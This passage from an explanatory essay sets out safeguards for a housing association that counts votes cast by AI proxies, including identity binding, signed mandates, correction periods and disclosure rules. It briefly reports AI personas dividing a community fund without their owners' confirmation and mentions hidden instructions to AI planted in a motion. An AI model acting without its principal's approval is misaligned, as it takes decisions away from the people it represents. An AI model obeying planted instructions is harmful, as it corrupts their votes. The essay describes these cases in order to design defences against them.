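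Ana also needs a practical alternative to her proxy. A paper ballot sent to every member gives her one, unless the association starts holding far more votes because members use proxies. Schneier and Sanders imagine that AI assistance could allow more frequent ballots with hundreds of items, which they see as a benefit. If a member spends 20 minutes on each motion, ten motions a year take a little over three hours, and 300 take 100 hours. Ana could still switch off her proxy, but she would have to find those 100 hours or give up most of her votes.

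## What rules does a group need before it counts votes cast by AI?

Ana's association can't leave every safeguard to individual members, because the result depends on all their votes. Its ballot would involve software from several providers, none of which could see or fix the others' mistakes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem among companies whose AI agents share a platform. No company controls the whole system, so each depends on rules they have all agreed to.

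After AI personas in the Edge Esmeralda trial divided a community fund without their owners' confirmation, Cosmos Institute listed eight things a group needs before software can legitimately represent people. In a housing association, they might mean the following.

| Need | What the association must decide | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which person each proxy belongs to | One member sends fifty proxies under invented names |
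| Standing | Who may send a proxy, and to which votes | A former owner's proxy votes on the levy |
| Seat weight | How much each proxy's vote counts | A member with two proxies counts twice |
| Correction | How a member can change a wrong vote, and until when | A misread instruction stands |
| Withdrawal | How a member ends a mandate | A proxy keeps voting after she has cancelled it |
| Recusal | When a proxy must stay out of a vote | A provider with a stake in a roofing firm votes on the roof |
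| Appeal | Who hears a complaint | The secretary judges a complaint about his own count |
| Human responsibility | Who answers for the mandate, the software and the count | Everyone blames the software |

A recusal rule should stop the software from voting but still let the member vote herself. People are also responsible for deciding who can put a result into effect. According to nsnodes, nobody had paid out the sums in the village's ledger, so people still had to decide when a recommendation became a decision.

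### Linking each proxy to one member

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "identity binding" to mean confirming who someone is and linking that identity to an AI agent, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. Without it, one person could swamp an online vote by opening many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack.

A housing association can already limit each owner to one proxy, because it has a register of owners. It can post a one-time code to each of them and accept one proxy per code. Edge Esmeralda also used one-time codes to confirm participants' identities. Online communities without a register have a harder task. They could use World ID, which was also available at Edge Esmeralda and proves that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who it is. World ID wouldn't show a housing association that the person owns a flat.

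### A mandate the association can check

The association also needs to know what Ana has allowed her proxy to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a digital permission that the user signs. A website could check it to confirm that it is dealing with an AI, whom the AI acts for and what that person has authorised. Until the next annual meeting, Ana's permission might let her proxy vote on behalf of flat 12 on any motion except a levy. If anyone altered the end date, her digital signature would no longer match the permission.

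Much of the technology already exists. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which let people give an app access to their calendar or use one account to log in to many websites. But there is no common way to check permissions that are passed along a chain, for example if Ana's provider gives the voting to another company's agent. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no widely used format carries a verifiable record of the whole chain. Under *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, the website would check every step in the chain, and no agent could pass on more power than it had received.

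Even when the signature is valid, the proxy may misjudge whether a motion is a levy. If the committee calls a levy a "special roof contribution", the proxy might conclude that it is free to vote. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that choosing the right permissions may itself depend on a model's judgment. It would be safer for the secretary to label each motion and for the website to allow or block the proxy's vote based on that label.

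The website also has to check the mandate each time the proxy votes. If Ana cancels it at 9:00 and the proxy votes at 9:05, the vote shouldn't count, and a time-stamped record of the check would settle any later argument. The website should also check the register of owners, because if Ana has sold her flat, her signature is still genuine but she has no vote to delegate. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that would link each AI system to a responsible person or company, but an association that wants to start now has to rely on its own records.

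### The European identity wallet

European associations may soon have an official tool for these checks. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app people can use to prove who they are and sign documents. The wallet can also hold certified statements about a person, including their powers to represent someone else. A "qualified" statement, which comes from an approved issuer, must give its start and end dates, any information needed to identify its scope, and a way to check that it is still valid. An association needs the same details about a proxy's mandate.

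Under the regulation, only a person or an organisation can be a wallet's user, so Ana's proxy couldn't have its own wallet. Rida argues that a statement in a wallet could still set out what an AI agent may do for its owner, such as spend up to €100, though how common this becomes depends on detailed EU rules and on when the wallets arrive. Using a wallet is voluntary, so the association would also have to offer members another way to identify themselves.

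The deadline for launching the wallets is 24 December 2026, but in mid-September Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 member states had done so. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cites a Latvian official who said that almost no country would be ready in time. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

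### Keeping records of a secret ballot

The association has to be able to find Ana's vote to correct it, but in a secret ballot nobody should be able to look up how she voted. One compromise is to give each ballot a random number. The secretary keeps the list of names and numbers and records whether each proxy's mandate was valid. The counters see numbers and votes but no names. Ana's receipt includes her number, which she can use to replace her vote. The secretary and a counter would have to work together to learn how she voted.

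Ana's proxy can keep a fuller log, with her instruction, its draft, its reasons and her approval. Chan and colleagues point out that a record of explicit approval makes it easier to establish who was responsible for an action. The association shouldn't collect these logs, because they reveal votes, but Ana could hand over her own if she complained.

The secretary should delete the list once the time for appeals has passed. If someone finds out a year later that a popular model was biased against levies, nobody will be able to tell whose votes were wrong. That is a loss, but by then the association could do little about the levy.

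### Correcting votes before the result is final

A longer correction period lets people catch more mistakes but delays the final result. Chan and colleagues warn that when people can easily undo an agent's actions, others can't rely on those actions, and users and developers have less reason to prevent errors. Three days seems reasonable for a roof levy if the committee waits for the final result before it signs a contract.

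The association should keep the count secret until the three days are over, because members who knew it could change their votes to reverse the result. But members then won't know if the vote is close, and knowing that might have persuaded more of them to check their votes.

All members, including those who voted by hand, should have the same three days to correct their votes. Otherwise only proxy users would get extra time to think. Low and colleagues suggest asking people who revise an agent's work whether the agent was wrong or they have changed their mind. The association would count both kinds of correction equally, but thirty reports of errors by one provider's proxies would give the secretary good reason to warn that provider's other users.

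### Limiting any one model

The association could also limit the damage from a shared fault by capping each model at 200 of the 1,000 votes. In the earlier example, a biased model that voted for everyone turned 520 votes for the levy into 478, a net loss of 42. If it cast only 200 votes, the net loss would be about 8, and the levy would pass with about 512.

But this works only if the other models don't lean the same way. If five models with 200 votes each had the same bias, the levy would lose all 42 votes again. Low and colleagues saw similar opinions on Habermolt and suspected that language models in general tend to converge on such topics.

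A limit also restricts choice. The 201st member who wanted a popular model would have to use another, even if it represented her less well. The secretary also can't see which model an app uses. An outside certifier could check, but certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that websites with a privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

The evidence that a limit would help is weak, so the association would do better to publish how many votes each provider's proxies cast. It could also require providers to report how often their proxies wrongly vote yes and how often they wrongly vote no.

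### Disclosing votes cast by AI

Members have a legitimate interest in knowing how much of a result came from software. But if the association published the names of proxy users, neighbours might take those members' votes less seriously. That would be especially unfair to someone who uses a proxy because she can't read the papers. The secretary needs to know which members have proxies, but everyone else needs only the number of votes cast by proxy. That number shouldn't be broken down by how the proxies voted. If only three members used proxies and all three proxies voted no, anyone who knew who those members were would know their votes.

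A disclosure rule can cover only software that submits the ballot, because the voting website can't detect whether a member who ticked the box herself had asked a chatbot for advice.

Chan and colleagues propose separate "agent channels" for AI traffic. If the secretary found hidden instructions to AI in a motion, he could then close the proxies' entrance to the website while people kept voting by hand. A proxy with Ana's password could still use the human entrance, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, are unreliable. The association therefore has to make the proxies' entrance more convenient than the human one, and it shouldn't penalise members for using it.

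### A model rule for the housing association

The association could adopt a rule like this:

1. A member may register one proxy. The member signs a mandate that lists what the proxy may vote on and expires at the next annual meeting, and may cancel it at any time.
2. The website checks the mandate and the register of owners whenever a proxy votes.
3. On a levy, the sale of the building or an expulsion, a proxy may submit only a vote that the member has approved for that motion. Without approval, it casts no vote.
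4. Providers must declare any financial interest in a motion. Their proxies may not vote on it, but their users may.
5. The association publishes the number of votes cast by each provider's proxies, without names.
6. When voting closes, every member receives a receipt and has 72 hours to correct the vote. The counters keep the provisional count secret until then.
7. If there are enough corrections to change the result, the counters recount. The secretary signs the final result and answers for the count.
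8. Within seven days, a member may appeal to three members who took no part in the count. They may order a recount or a new ballot.

Local law may require changes, such as paper ballots for levies in California.

Suppose Ana's proxy misreads the motion and drafts a yes vote. Under this rule, the proxy can't submit the vote until she approves it. If she approves it without reading, she can still notice the mistake on her receipt and change her vote to no.

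### The levy vote under the model rule

A harder case for the rule is one in which every member uses the biased model and approves its draft without reading it. The levy then loses 478 to 522. Of the 1,000 votes, 62 are wrong, because 52 supporters have voted no and 10 opponents have voted yes.

A switch from no to yes moves the margin by two, because one side gains a vote and the other loses one. The margin is 44, so 22 switches produce a tie, which isn't enough to pass the levy, and 23 pass it by 501 to 499. The counters therefore recount if they receive at least 23 corrections. Withdrawing a no vote moves the margin by only one, so reversing the result would take 45 withdrawals.

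Some corrections will go the other way, from the opponents whose proxies voted yes.

| Share of the 62 who correct their vote | No to yes | Yes to no | Votes after corrections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5 | 1 | 482 to 518 | Fails, no recount |
| 50% | 26 | 5 | 499 to 501 | Fails after a recount |
| 60% | 31 | 6 | 503 to 497 | Passes after a recount |
| 100% | 52 | 10 | 520 to 480 | Passes after a recount |

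About 55 per cent of the affected members would have to correct their votes for the levy to pass. The 9 per cent in the first row is roughly the share of Habermolt users who had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. At that rate, the counters would receive six corrections and the levy would still fail, although 520 members wanted it.

Six corrections could also mean that only six votes were wrong. To find out, the secretary could phone 100 randomly chosen members during the 72 hours and ask each to check their receipt and say only whether it is right. About six of them would report an error if 62 votes were wrong, but probably one or none would if only six were. At five minutes each, the calls would take a little over eight hours, which seems worthwhile for an expensive roof. If three or more members reported errors, the association could extend the deadline and contact everyone.

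It would be better still to prevent the errors, and Low and colleagues argue that platforms should try to reduce the need for corrections. The association could change its approval rule so that the proxy has to ask "yes, no or abstain?" before it shows a draft. Members could then no longer let the proxy's bias through by approving a draft unread, although its explanation of the motion might still influence their answer. They would lose some of the time a proxy saves them, but only on levies, expulsions and the sale of the building.
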